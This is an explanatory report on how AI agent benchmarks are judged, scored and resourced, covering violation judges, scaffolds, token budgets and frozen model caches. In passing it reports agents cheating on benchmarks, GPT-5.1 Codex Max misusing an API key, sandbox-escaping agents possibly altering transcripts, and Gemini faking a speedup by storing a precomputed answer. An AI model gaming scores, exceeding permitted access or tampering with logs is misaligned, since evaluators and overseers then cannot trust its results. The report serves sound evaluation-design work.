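PostTrainBench's judge, an agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex, decides separately whether each run's training data was contaminated and whether the agent used a forbidden model. Rank and colleagues did not ask the judge to check for misuse of the OpenAI key, so it could pass a run in which an agent misused the key, as GPT-5.1 Codex Max did.

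The judge is told to count a possible overlap with the test as a violation, but to report no contamination if the arguments against it outweigh those for it. These instructions are also hard to reconcile, and two careful judges could reach different verdicts on the same dataset. Rank and colleagues accept that their judge may miss violations or flag ones that didn't happen, but they don't give its error rates.

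Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. In BAITBENCH, the two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 93.6% of runs. Prasad and colleagues also compared them with human labels. On the 25 cases where people and both judges gave a clear answer, each judge matched the human label 19 times. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of these cases, but in five of the 23 they both disagreed with the human label. The researchers chose difficult cases for this check, so the judges are probably more accurate on ordinary runs. The researchers found no significant sign that either judge favoured agents from its own developer.

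A judge's verdict also depends on the transcript it receives. An agent that has broken out of its sandbox may be able to alter its transcript, so Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to also monitor the sandbox from outside, for instance by recording its network traffic.

### How judging errors change a score

The figures in this example are invented, although the base score and the number of violations match PostTrainBench's results for Claude Opus 4.6. An agent has 84 runs and breaks the rules in 12 of them. Its 72 honest runs average 24, and the untrained base models average 7.5. If the judge finds every violation and the evaluator gives those runs the base score, the agent's mean is

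$$\frac{72 \times 24 + 12 \times 7.5}{84} \approx 21.6.$$

Now suppose that the judge wrongly flags 4 honest runs and misses 3 of the 12 violations, and that each missed run keeps a score of 40. The mean becomes

$$\frac{68 \times 24 + 13 \times 7.5 + 3 \times 40}{84} \approx 22.0.$$

This is close to the correct 21.6 only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. The mean would be 20.9 with the false alarms alone and 22.8 with the misses alone. That 1.9-point difference is larger than the gap between first and second place on PostTrainBench's March leaderboard. Each miss changes the mean about twice as much as each false alarm, because a miss leaves a score 32.5 points too high, while a false alarm removes 16.5 points.

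### Scoring a run that broke the rules

Evaluators treat violations in several ways. The table applies them to the same invented agent, assuming a perfect judge.

| Treatment of the 12 runs | Agent's mean |
|---|---|
| Keep their scores of 40 | 26.3 |
| Give them the base model's score | 21.6 |
| Give them zero | 20.6 |
| Exclude them | 24.0 |
| Run them again | 24.0, if the new runs are honest and average 24 |

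PostTrainBench gives a flagged run the base model's score, as if the agent had not improved the model. This fits a benchmark that measures improvement, but the penalty depends on the task. A flagged run keeps about 20 points on GSM8K and only 1.5 on BFCL, because those are the base models' scores.

Giving a run a zero for a violation ranks it below a run in which the agent did nothing. That may suit an evaluator who wants one score for both skill and obedience, but it makes the score harder to read as a measure of skill. On a pass/fail task, a zero is the same as a fail. CAISI suggests that evaluators automatically mark violations as failures when they are common, and find and discard the affected runs when they are rare.

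Discarding runs is fair only if the violations are spread evenly. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 24.7% on HumanEval over 12 runs. If the judge flagged eight separate runs, as the counts suggest, and each received its base model's score, the other four must have averaged at least 36%. Excluding the flagged runs would raise the agent's average by more than 11 points. But three of the remaining four runs would use the same base model, SmolLM3-3B, so the new average would be a poor measure of how the agent did with the other three models.

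Ellington and colleagues faced a similar choice with attempts that failed to produce a usable result. They measured what share of a published model's advantage over a trivial prediction the agent's simple model recovered. The average over the 36 tasks was 85.7% when they excluded the 23 failed attempts out of 180, and 79.6% when they counted them as zero. The six lowest-scoring tasks all had at least one failed attempt, so excluding the failures probably made the agent look better than it was. The median stayed at 95.5% because a few very low results affect it much less than the average.

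If evaluators repeat a run after a violation, they don't have to invent a score for the old one. Extending the blocklist first, as BOTTLED's researchers did, makes the same violation less likely. Repeating 12 PostTrainBench runs would cost up to $360 in processor time, and some agents might break the rules again. Evaluators who repeat runs until all are clean should report the number of violations separately, because the final score won't show how often the agent cheated.

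The choice can matter far more than it does in the invented example. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. METR did not consider these figures robust, and its tasks already gave unreliable estimates above 16 hours. Even so, quoting one of the figures without its counting rule would leave out the main reason for its size.

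### Publishing transcripts and configurations

Readers can account for such choices only if evaluators publish them. Angulo and colleagues propose a short record to accompany every score. In it, the evaluator marks each type of contamination as controlled, not controlled, not applicable or unknown. The record also describes the scaffold and the resources the agent had.

Two coders from outside the research team checked how often existing reports give this information. Of 38 reports, 13% fully described the scaffold and resources. In 21 reports, the tested system could reach outside information, but only one of those 21 fully stated what the evaluators had done about answers acquired during the test. These rates are rough because the coders often disagreed about whether an agent had a way to acquire answers. Still, so many reports lacked this information that better coding would probably not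 close the gap.

CAISI recommends that evaluators publish their transcripts so that others can look for cheating and confirm that different groups ran a test under the same conditions. An evaluator who wants to keep part of a test private can publish transcripts for a representative sample of tasks. If even that would reveal confidential material, CAISI suggests publishing the test's configuration and the method used to review the transcripts.

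CAISI also asks benchmark makers to document which resources an agent should have, including internet access, and which rules the prompt should contain. They should supply the intended solutions in a format that an AI judge can read. Because a public solution file could leak the answers, CAISI suggests that they might share it only on request.

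## When limited access hides what an agent can do

Blocking websites and capping budgets prevents some leaks, but it can also remove resources the agent would have used legitimately. This can lead to under-elicitation, where the agent scores below what it could achieve because the evaluator gave it too few tools, too little time or an unsuitable scaffold. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists carefully written prompts and access to external tools among the ways to improve a finished model's performance, so an evaluator who neglects them may underestimate the model.

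### The lower-bound argument

Evaluators often treat the score from a restricted test as a lower bound, meaning that the agent can do at least this well. The argument has two premises:

1. The test gives the agent fewer resources than a real user would.
2. Some of the agent's abilities appear only with those resources.

If both are true, the agent's successes in the test are good evidence of ability, but its failures are weak evidence of inability.

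The conclusion needs more than these premises, however. Write the reported score as

$$S = C - u + \ell,$$

where *C* is the score the agent would earn with a real user's resources and no leaked answers, *u* is what it loses because resources are missing, and *ℓ* is what it gains from leaked answers or from help that a real user wouldn't have. The premises make *u* positive. The score is a lower bound on *C* only if *ℓ* is no larger than *u*.

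Benchmarks often provide such help even when nothing has leaked. PostTrainBench, for example, includes a scoring script, so an agent can always check whether its last change worked. An engineer building a general assistant has no script that measures everything its users will want. A high PostTrainBench score could therefore overstate how well the agent would do that job, even though the agent had only one processor and ten hours.

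A limit also doesn't hide what an agent can do if the agent never reaches it. In PostTrainBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped two or three hours into a ten-hour limit. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit, but agents often stopped well before ten hours, and they dropped the experiment.

Finally, the argument assumes that an extra resource doesn't make the agent worse, which several experiments contradict. The assumption is still reasonable for users who try several setups and keep the best one, because they can leave out a resource they know hurts performance.

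### Scaffolds

Changing the scaffold had the largest effect in PostTrainBench. Rank and colleagues ran three models both in their developers' scaffolds and in OpenCode, which BOTTLED uses.

| Model | Developer's own scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | 17.3 |

The untrained base models average 7.5, so an evaluator who had used only OpenCode would have concluded that GPT-5.1 Codex Max could barely improve a model. The order of the three models also changes, with GPT-5.1 Codex Max first in one column and last in the other. The paper's text gives GPT-5.1 Codex Max's score in Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold, as 20.2 instead of 19.7, but the difference is too small to matter here. The OpenCode scores come from a single run of each pairing, but the 12-point gap is far larger than the variation between runs.

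Newer models seem to depend less on the scaffold. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on 36 research and optimisation tasks in up to three scaffolds, with three runs per task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the choice of scaffold changed a model's average score by at most 0.055 and the average of its best runs by at most 0.035. The ranking of the three models did not change. The scaffold mainly affected how consistently a model did well.

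Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested which parts of a scaffold matter, using MLE-bench competitions with fixed hardware and time. In the most restricted condition, the model received a description of the task and data and had to write a complete program in one reply. If the program crashed, the model got the error message and could try again. In the other condition, the same model could open files, run commands and correct its own mistakes. This access produced the largest improvement in the study, and even a fairly weak model benefited.

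Further additions helped little. The researchers compared four strategies for searching through possible solutions over 24 hours and found no significant difference between them. They then let the agent work in one long session and decide for itself what to try next. On a subset of 14 competitions, this simple agent won a medal in 55.7% of runs. When three such agents worked in parallel and could message each other, the rate fell to 33.3%. About two thirds of this drop came from choosing the wrong solution to submit. If every run had submitted its best solution, the three agents would have won medals in 53.0% of runs and the single agent in 60.4%.

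On a larger set of 30 competitions, the simple agent won medals in 62.5% with the model GLM 5.2, compared with 47.1% for the best of four published scaffolds using the same model. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one of the published scaffolds had a higher average than the simple agent, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Brilliantov and colleagues designed the simple agent themselves and acknowledge that they may have tuned it more carefully than the published scaffolds.

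These results are compatible with the 12-point gap in PostTrainBench. A scaffold that doesn't suit a model can hide most of the model's ability, while adding elaborate features to a scaffold that already works may reveal very little more. An evaluator would therefore learn more from trying a second ordinary scaffold than from making the first one more complex.

### Time, effort and tokens

More time usually helps up to a point. In PostTrainBench, agents averaged about 10% to 12% after one hour. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving until the ten-hour limit, so the time limit alone could make its score a lower bound on what it can do. In 24-hour runs on MLE-bench, Brilliantov and colleagues saw most of the improvement in the first five to ten hours, with occasional jumps later.

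Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much text they produce while working out what to do. An evaluator can't assume that the highest setting brings out the most ability. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored best at medium effort (19.7), ahead of high (17.2) and low (15.5). At high effort, the agent used almost twice as many tokens as at medium, and Rank and colleagues suspect that it lost information because the scaffold had to condense its context more often. But they give the spread of the medium-effort runs as 2.5 points in one place and 8.3 in another, and if the larger figure is right, the difference between medium and high could easily be chance. GPT-5.3 Codex did better at high effort than at medium, scoring 17.8 instead of 13.8 while using 2.8 times as many tokens.

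#### BOTTLED without the cut-off

BOTTLED's token limit stopped 21 of 60 runs, eight of them before the agent had delivered a complete file of answers. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs with the same stated budget but without the cut-off. The table shows how some of the average scores changed and compares the new scores with the model's direct score, which it gets by answering a sample of the items one at a time.

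| Model and task | With cut-off | Without cut-off | Compared with direct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, RAID | 0.713 | 0.929 | Higher |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, RAID | 0.500 | 0.800 | About 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, MAVE | 0.184 | 0.386 | About 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ESCI | 0.198 | 0.272 | About 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's original 0.500 on RAID is what an agent would get for submitting no answers, so the token limit had hidden all of its ability on that task. On ESCI, the agent did poorly even when the limit didn't cut it off. Across the benchmark, 48 of the 60 original runs scored clearly below the model's direct score, and 47 still did after the repeats. The token limit therefore explains some very low scores, but not why most runs fell below the direct score.

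The gains probably overstate the limit's effect somewhat. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated only the runs that had hit the limit, including the eight without a complete file. An agent that has delivered nothing can hardly do worse on a second attempt, and some of the repeated runs would have gone better the second time by chance, even with the limit in place.

Some agents failed with almost all of their token budget left. In one ESCI run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the input file with a tool that showed only the first 49 lines. It ignored the tool's warning, answered 49 of the 2.62 million items and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens unused.

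#### Much larger budgets

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, describes experiments with far larger token budgets. About 8% of its narrow hacking tasks required a budget of at least ten million tokens to solve. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, where an agent can't easily check its answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

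AISI also found that longer tasks need more tokens. If *h* is the time a skilled person needs for a task and *T* is the smallest number of tokens with which any agent solved it, then roughly

$$T \propto h^{\alpha}, \qquad 0.7 \le \alpha \le 1.0.$$

With *α* = 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which usually matter most for judging what an agent could do unsupervised.

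Token limits can greatly change headline figures. AISI estimates that the best current models complete hacking tasks about two hours long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens per task. With 50 million, the length rises to about 14 hours at the same success rate. If tokens had been the only obstacle, a budget 20 times larger should have extended the length at least twentyfold. It grew only about sevenfold, which suggests that other weaknesses also held the models back. The comparison is rough because the formula describes the successes that use the fewest tokens, while the estimate requires an 80% success rate.

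The token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the upward trend over the past year is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An evaluator who keeps the same small budget every year to make scores comparable will underestimate the newest models most.

### Access to earlier work

None of these experiments varied which models, papers or websites the agent could use. The fall in scores without internet access, described earlier, was measured on question answering and software repair tasks. It is therefore unclear how much evaluators underestimate an agent's ability when they withhold checkpoints or papers in machine-learning tasks, where these resources should matter most.

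The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who varied the notes an agent received. Seven models each wrote lessons from their best run on one task, and attempted other tasks of the same kind with those notes. The researchers compared the results on 19 tasks with earlier runs without notes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved by 0.093 on average, GPT-5.5 by 0.063 and Claude Opus 4.7 by only 0.001, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined by 0.017. DeepSeek's notes included instructions to check its work and undo failed changes. It scored zero in 13 of 57 runs without the notes, and in none with them.

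All three models that the researchers tested this way did better with short notes than with access to all the files from the earlier run. This may be because an agent with all the files has to find the relevant parts. Notes could also mislead an agent. Opus 4.7 spent six rounds applying a technique from its notes to a problem where that technique only slowed the program down.

One of Gemini's improvements was false. It came on a task that required a faster program for computing SHA-256, a standard digital fingerprint of data. Gemini's notes led it to store the answer during a warm-up phase and return it during the timed test. Its best score on the task rose by 0.620, though the calculation was no faster. This added about 0.033 to Gemini's average best score across 19 tasks. That average rose by only 0.003, so it would have fallen without the trick. Notes that can help an agent work better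 can also lead it to exploit the scoring.

### Equal conditions for humans and agents

Evaluators can reduce the uncertainty about hidden ability by giving people the same resources as the agent. Wijk, Lin and colleagues did this in *RE-Bench* with seven machine-learning research tasks. Agents and experts both received a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 processors and a way to score their progress. The human results come from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The reasoning is that agents that do much worse than experts under the same conditions probably can't replace them.

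Which group did better depended on the time allowed. The researchers combined separate attempts into a total time budget and counted the best result.

| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

A short test would have made the agents look better than the experts. The agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast, which helped them greatly when time was short, while the experts made better use of additional hours. A short time limit could therefore lead an evaluator to overestimate agents relative to people, even if both groups would have scored higher with more time. The agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so experts would probably take much longer to overtake agents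 running on current models, if they did at all.

Equal hours also don't mean equal cost. Wijk and colleagues note that tokens are very cheap compared with expert labour, so a company with a fixed budget could pay for many more attempts by an agent than by a person. Equal conditions remove a bias from the comparison on these tasks, but the tasks still have clearer goals and quicker feedback than ordinary research.

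### A large budget on unpublished questions

Research without a scoring script is a better test of whether large resources reveal hidden ability. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each of the central questions from two papers that were not yet public to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data no longer resembles what a model for tabular data was built to handle.

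Each agent had six days, $3,000 for AI calls, credit for processors and full access to the open web to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The original researchers then reviewed the paper as they would a conference submission. The agent could search the whole web without finding the researchers' results, so this design avoids much of the usual conflict between giving an agent web access and keeping the answers from it.

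The agents completed all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. But both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small, weak experiments. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

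More money would probably not have helped, since both agents left more than half of their API budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues had also told them how long to spend exploring ideas before writing. One agent planned 42 hours for this but settled on a method after five. At the original deadline, the researchers gave the agents another 24 hours because they wanted to see them at their best. One agent used the time for a nine-hour experiment that failed.

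The result does not prove that Opus 4.8 lacked the ability. The agents might have needed a scaffold that made them use the time, and many of the researchers' collaborators thought a better scaffold or model could help. To check this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures. A fault in one scaffold is therefore an unlikely explanation, though two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers also had their own preferred approaches to the questions and knew that an AI had written the papers.

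The extra resources may have achieved so little because the agents in this study could check whether an experiment ran, but had no comparable test of whether it was worth running. In AISI's results, bigger budgets helped most where agents could check their own work, for example by running code.

### What METR and AISI recommend

In a note on metrics, METR (2026) proposes that a single score is enough if further spending hardly changes it, but that the metric must account for spending if the score still changes a lot. The same rule could apply to time or tools. If an evaluator doubles a resource and the score doesn't change, there is some reason to believe that the resource wasn't limiting the agent.

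AISI applies a similar test to token budgets. If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, it treats the result as a lower bound. It now evaluates leading models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" beyond which extra tokens no longer help a model complete harder tasks. It also reports how reliably a model succeeds at each budget. Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* likewise proposes plotting performance against computing power instead of reporting single scores.

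Such curves are expensive to produce. A full evaluation in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* runs each of 107 tasks five times with up to 50 million tokens per run, for a total of up to 26.75 billion tokens. Evaluators also have to choose the scaffold carefully, because it affects both cost and score. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), costs differed by a factor of 33 on identical tasks in one comparison of agent configurations.

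When evaluators plot performance against token budget, they keep the other access conditions fixed. AISI's experiments can show that a model needs 50 million tokens for a task, but not whether it could do the task with five million and a better tool. Evaluators can't test every combination, so they need to vary the resources that a real user is most likely to add.

### Ranking models and judging danger

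Each added resource may let the agent show more of its ability, which reduces *u*, but it may also expose answers or shortcuts, which increases *ℓ*. How an evaluator should weigh these errors depends on the decision the score will inform.

For a ranking, only differences matter. If two agents *A* and *B* take the same test, the gap between their scores is

$$S_A - S_B = (C_A - C_B) - (u_A - u_B) + (\ell_A - \ell_B).$$

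A test without internet access can still rank two agents correctly if it underestimates both by the same amount, such as 20 points. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* gives some support for this, because 20 runs stopped at one million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. But the errors are often unequal. Using OpenCode lowered GPT-5.1 Codex Max's score by 12 points but did not lower Claude Opus 4.5's, which reversed their order. Contamination can affect agents just as unevenly, as the PostTrainBench audit showed.

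A safety judgement usually compares one model against a threshold. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards if a model can solve half of a set of hacking tasks, and the model solves 42% offline and 58% with open internet access. The transcripts show that it solved 12% of the tasks by copying published solutions. Its proper score is 46% if it could have solved none of those tasks itself, and 58% if it could have solved all of them.

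The offline score is a sound lower bound here, but it doesn't help with the decision, which depends on whether the model could exceed 50%. An evaluator who relied on that score might release a dangerous model without the safeguards. It would be safer to act as if the model had crossed the threshold, at least until the evaluator has rerun the tasks on which it copied published solutions, with those solutions blocked.

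Overestimating an agent's abilities can also cause problems. A developer may delay a harmless model or pay for safeguards it doesn't need, and if evaluators always assume a large hidden ability, no test result can reassure them. METR (2024) tried not to make its example protocol for testing dangerous abilities overly conservative in this kind of judgement. The reasonable margin for hidden ability depends on how much harm an underestimate could cause and how much scores still rise with added resources.

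BOTTLED's rule that an agent may call only its own model makes rankings over time fairer. But a criminal would use whichever models worked best, including ones released after the benchmark, so an evaluator measuring the most harm an agent could do should drop the rule.

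## Frozen model caches: what they are and how they are built

As better open models appear, an agent tested next year could score higher than one tested today without being more skilled. An evaluator can prevent this by giving every agent the same frozen model cache, a stored set of checkpoints that doesn't change from one evaluation to the next.

The word "cache" can be misleading here because it normally means a local copy that saves time. Hugging Face's software, for example, keeps a copy of each model it downloads so that programs don't have to download it again. A cache restricts an agent to the stored models only if the agent can't get others elsewhere.

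### Four arrangements

People may use "cache" for any of four arrangements, and only some of them keep newer models away from the agent.

| Arrangement | What the agent can load | Can it load models released later? |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience cache | The stored models and anything else on the internet | Yes |
| Closed cache | Only the models that a curator chose and stored | No |
| Dated mirror | Everything that a model hub, such as Hugging Face, offered on a given date | No |
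| Single supplied model | The one model that the task requires | Only if the agent may also download others |

If the agent is given a mirror of Hugging Face from a fixed date, it has to search through a huge number of models, many of them poor or irrelevant, as an engineer would. When evaluators instead provide a closed cache of 30 good models, they have already done much of that searching for the agent. But Hugging Face hosts far more than most evaluators could store, so a mirror would probably have to be partial, for example limited to models below a certain size.

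Evaluators can also combine these arrangements. PostTrainBench supplies a convenience cache along with the single base model that the agent is to train. In 1GC-7RC, the segmentation task has a closed cache of two image models, with no internet access.

### The cache in PostTrainBench

In PostTrainBench's prompt, Rank and colleagues tell the agent to stay in its current directory but let it use the Hugging Face cache, which is in the home folder. The agent also has unrestricted internet access, so the rule gives it some extra files but doesn't limit which models it can load.

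The cache may also change between runs. By default, Hugging Face's software puts new downloads in the same folder as the old ones. If the evaluator doesn't restore that folder after each run, the next agent may find the models and datasets that an earlier one selected. Agents on DoGBench copied each other's work in a similar way because they shared a computer. Rank and colleagues' published setup instructions require fuse-overlayfs, a program that can put a temporary writable layer over files without changing them. This could prevent the problem, but the instructions don't explain what the program is for.

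Researchers have since moved to newer versions of the benchmark. *RSI-Prime* (2026) reports results on version 1.2, still with one H100 and ten hours. It is unclear whether that version also combines the cache with open internet access, or whether AI companies close the cache when they run the benchmark themselves.

### A single model for the task

In RE-Bench, Wijk and colleagues give agents and human experts two tasks that each centre on a particular model. One is to fine-tune GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to answer questions. The other is to build a scaffold with which an older GPT model solves programming contest problems in Rust. A newer model would make both tasks much easier.

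An evaluator can easily keep GPT-2 fixed by storing its public weights. This is harder with a model that runs only on a company's servers, because the company can change or retire it, and then nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared scaffolds that ran the same model, so it had to make sure the model didn't change during the study. Before each stage, a program checked which model the provider was serving. One of the models, DeepSeek V3.2, has public weights and is hosted by several companies. Arjmandi used a single host and turned off automatic switching to others, since another host might run a compressed version of the weights. At one point, the program was checking a different host from the one the study used, and Arjmandi had to correct it.

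Asking a model to identify itself is a poor substitute for such a check. The program asked DeepSeek's model when its training data ended and got three different dates between July 2023 and July 2024.

### Building a closed cache

#### Choosing and pinning

The curator begins with a list of models and datasets that an engineer might want for the tasks. On Hugging Face, a model's name normally leads to the latest version of its files, which the owner can change at any time. Every version also has a commit hash, a long identifier that always refers to the same files. For each model and dataset, the curator chooses a version, records its hash and downloads it.

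The curator also has to fix the versions of the software libraries, because a stored model is useless if the frozen library is too old to load that type of model.

It is worth having the curator search each dataset for test questions at this stage, before any agent uses it. This is impractical when agents choose datasets freely from the internet. Such a search would probably have found the mislabelled BFCL data.

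#### Storing complete models

Running a model requires its weights, a configuration file that describes its structure, and tokenizer files for converting text into tokens. Some models also need their own Python code.

*Setting up vLLM in an airgapped environment*, a forum discussion about running language models without an internet connection, recommends checking for these files. It warns that the program vLLM doesn't always download every file for private or restricted-access models. vLLM may also need the full path to the stored version instead of the model's usual name, so the agent has to know where the files are.

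A small omission from a closed cache can ruin a run. In PostTrainBench, an agent fetched a missing configuration file for Gemma-3-4B. With a closed cache, it could have done so only if the curator had stored that file.

The curator should also keep each model's licence, because some licences restrict who may use or copy the files. Text collections can have similar restrictions. *DeepResearchGym* (2025), a free search service for testing research agents, offers one of its collections immediately but requires users to sign a research-only agreement for the other.

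#### Closing the network

An evaluator can put Hugging Face's libraries in offline mode by setting the variable `HF_HUB_OFFLINE` to 1, so that they load only local files. Otherwise, they may try to contact the website first and waste time on a connection that doesn't work.

An agent with a command line can turn offline mode off or download files with another program, so the evaluator also has to block network access with controls outside the sandbox.

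The stored files should be read-only, or one agent could change a model that the next one uses. But some software needs to write files as it runs. Hugging Face's dataset library, for instance, converts the data and saves the result. So the evaluator can give each run a separate writable folder and delete it afterwards.

Before the first run, the evaluator should load every stored model in the disconnected sandbox to check that none are missing. According to *Enable TIMM pretrained model caching on shared HF cache*, automated benchmarks of image models in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, failed when the models weren't in the cache, because offline mode blocked the downloads. PyTorch's developers added a command that downloads all the models in advance, a separate cache folder for each pinned version, and a marker file to confirm that the cache is ready.

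A failed model load is easy to notice in an automated software test, but an agent being tested might switch to a worse model without reporting it. The evaluator might then mistake the result for poor judgement.

#### Requests for a missing model

Even a carefully chosen cache will lack some models that agents request. An agent that sees only a download error may spend an hour trying to repair the connection. A clear message that the model is not part of the test would save that time. BOTTLED's proxy returns a similar message for blocked addresses.

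The evaluator should not replace the missing model with a similar one without saying so, because the agent would draw conclusions about a model it never used. A reviewer reading the transcript could make the same mistake.

A log of these requests is useful for finding gaps in the cache. If many agents ask for the same missing model, the cache probably lacks something that an engineer would use. The curator should add the model only in a new, separately numbered version of the cache, because otherwise agents tested later on the same version would have more to work with than those tested earlier. The log will understate demand, since an agent that has seen a list of the stored models has little reason to ask for others.

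### What the curator decides

#### The cut-off date

The owner of a model can replace its weights long after first publishing it. The curator should therefore take each model's last version from before the cut-off date, rather than the current version of every model whose page existed by then.

The best time to build the cache is at the cut-off, because owners can delete models. A curator who tries to reconstruct the cache two years later will find that some models are gone.

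#### The size limit

The storage a model needs is roughly

$$\text{size} = N \times b,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *b* the number of bytes used to store each one. Developers commonly use two bytes. A model with 4 billion parameters then takes up about 8 GB, and one with 70 billion about 140 GB. A cache of 2,000 GB could hold 250 of the smaller models but only 14 of the larger ones.

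The agent's hardware also limits which models are useful to include. An H100 usually has 80 GB of memory, so it can't hold the 70-billion-parameter model unless the model is compressed or partly kept in slower storage. A curator who includes many models this large may fill the cache with files that agents can hardly use.

#### Instruction-tuned models

If the task is to turn a base model into an assistant, the curator has good reason to leave the developer's own instruction-tuned version out of the cache, so that even an agent that ignores the rules can't submit it.

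Names don't reliably show which models are instruction-tuned. Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM3-3B are instruction-tuned but have no label for it in their names, while Google marks its instruction-tuned Gemma model with "IT". A curator who removed every model with "instruct" in its name would miss the official instruction-tuned versions of all four PostTrainBench models.

A single cache may also not work for every task. In PostTrainBench, an agent training the base version of Qwen3-4B is not allowed to use Qwen3-4B, but an agent training SmolLM3-3B may use it as a teacher. To enforce this through the cache, the evaluator would have to hide different files in different runs.

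#### Teacher models

If the cache has no strong teacher model, the agent has to rely on stored datasets or examples it writes itself, so the task depends more on how well it selects data. Including a strong teacher shifts the task toward generating good examples, filtering them and training on them. Engineers do both kinds of work, and the curator has to decide which one the test should measure.

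The curator can fix the stored teachers but not the agent's own model, which can also act as a teacher.

#### The catalogue

On Hugging Face, an agent can normally read a description of each model, often with benchmark scores and some information about the training data. If the curator of a frozen cache leaves these descriptions out, the agent sees only a folder of model names and has to guess what many of the models do from what it already knows.

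An agent whose training data ends before a stored model was released may not recognise the model's name and may choose an older, weaker one. This could favour agents with more recent training data. A short description of every model would reduce the difference, but a list that recommends a model for each task would make the choice for the agent.

### Frozen text collections for search agents

No published benchmark appears to both document a closed model cache and measure its effect by running the same agents with open downloads, so the size of that effect is unknown. Researchers who test search agents have more experience with frozen resources, because several groups have replaced the live web with a fixed collection of documents. *CAFE* (2026) explains that live search is closer to how people use these agents, but its results change over time, which makes experiments hard to control or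 repeat.

#### How BrowseComp-Plus was built

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, built such a collection for BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. It had 1,266 questions and answers but no list of supporting web pages. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find pages that supported every clue. They dropped 124 questions because o3 didn't provide usable evidence, and another 137 because they failed to copy one or more of the pages.

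Fourteen students then checked the remaining 1,005 questions, which took over 400 hours. They marked the passages that supported each clue and searched for more pages when the evidence was incomplete. In the end, 830 questions passed.

A collection with only the right pages would have been too easy to search, so Chen and colleagues added misleading ones. They had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, sent these to a Google search service and copied the results. The finished collection has 100,195 documents. On average, each question has 6.1 documents with evidence and about 76 that are likely to distract the agent.

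Chen and colleagues prefer this collection to live search because it is cheaper, anyone can repeat the experiments, and every agent searches the same documents. But scores on it are a poor estimate of how an agent would do on the live web, because the collection is tiny by comparison and is certain to contain evidence for every question. The researchers also lost about a third of the original questions, probably including some of the hardest to research.

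#### The search tool

Even when the set of documents is fixed, how easily an agent can find them can still depend on the search tool. Chen and colleagues tested the same models with two search tools, BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. BM25 matches the words in a query to the words in each document, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a trained model that compares the meaning of the query with that of each document.

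| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% |

The better search tool raised scores by 14 to 22 points on the same documents, and four of the six models more than doubled their scores. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may work around a weak search tool better.

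The tool also limited how much the agent could read. Each search returned five documents, each cut to its first 512 tokens to save money. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer didn't appear in the shortened version of any document the students had marked as containing it. An agent could answer those questions correctly only by piecing the answer together from other evidence or remembering it.

A model cache could have a similar problem. Two evaluators might store identical checkpoints and still get different scores, because one gives agents a searchable catalogue and the other gives them only a folder. If the evaluators report only the list of models, readers won't be able to tell why the scores differ.

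#### Larger collections

Other frozen collections don't depend on a particular set of questions. *DeepResearchGym* lets agents search two large collections of web pages, ClueWeb22 and FineWeb, and open stored copies of the pages. Agents can search and read much as they would online, but the pages never change. A model cache could work the same way, using a server to answer ordinary download requests from stored files. RetroSearch, the search system used in the Deep Research Bench benchmark, is another frozen collection for search agents.

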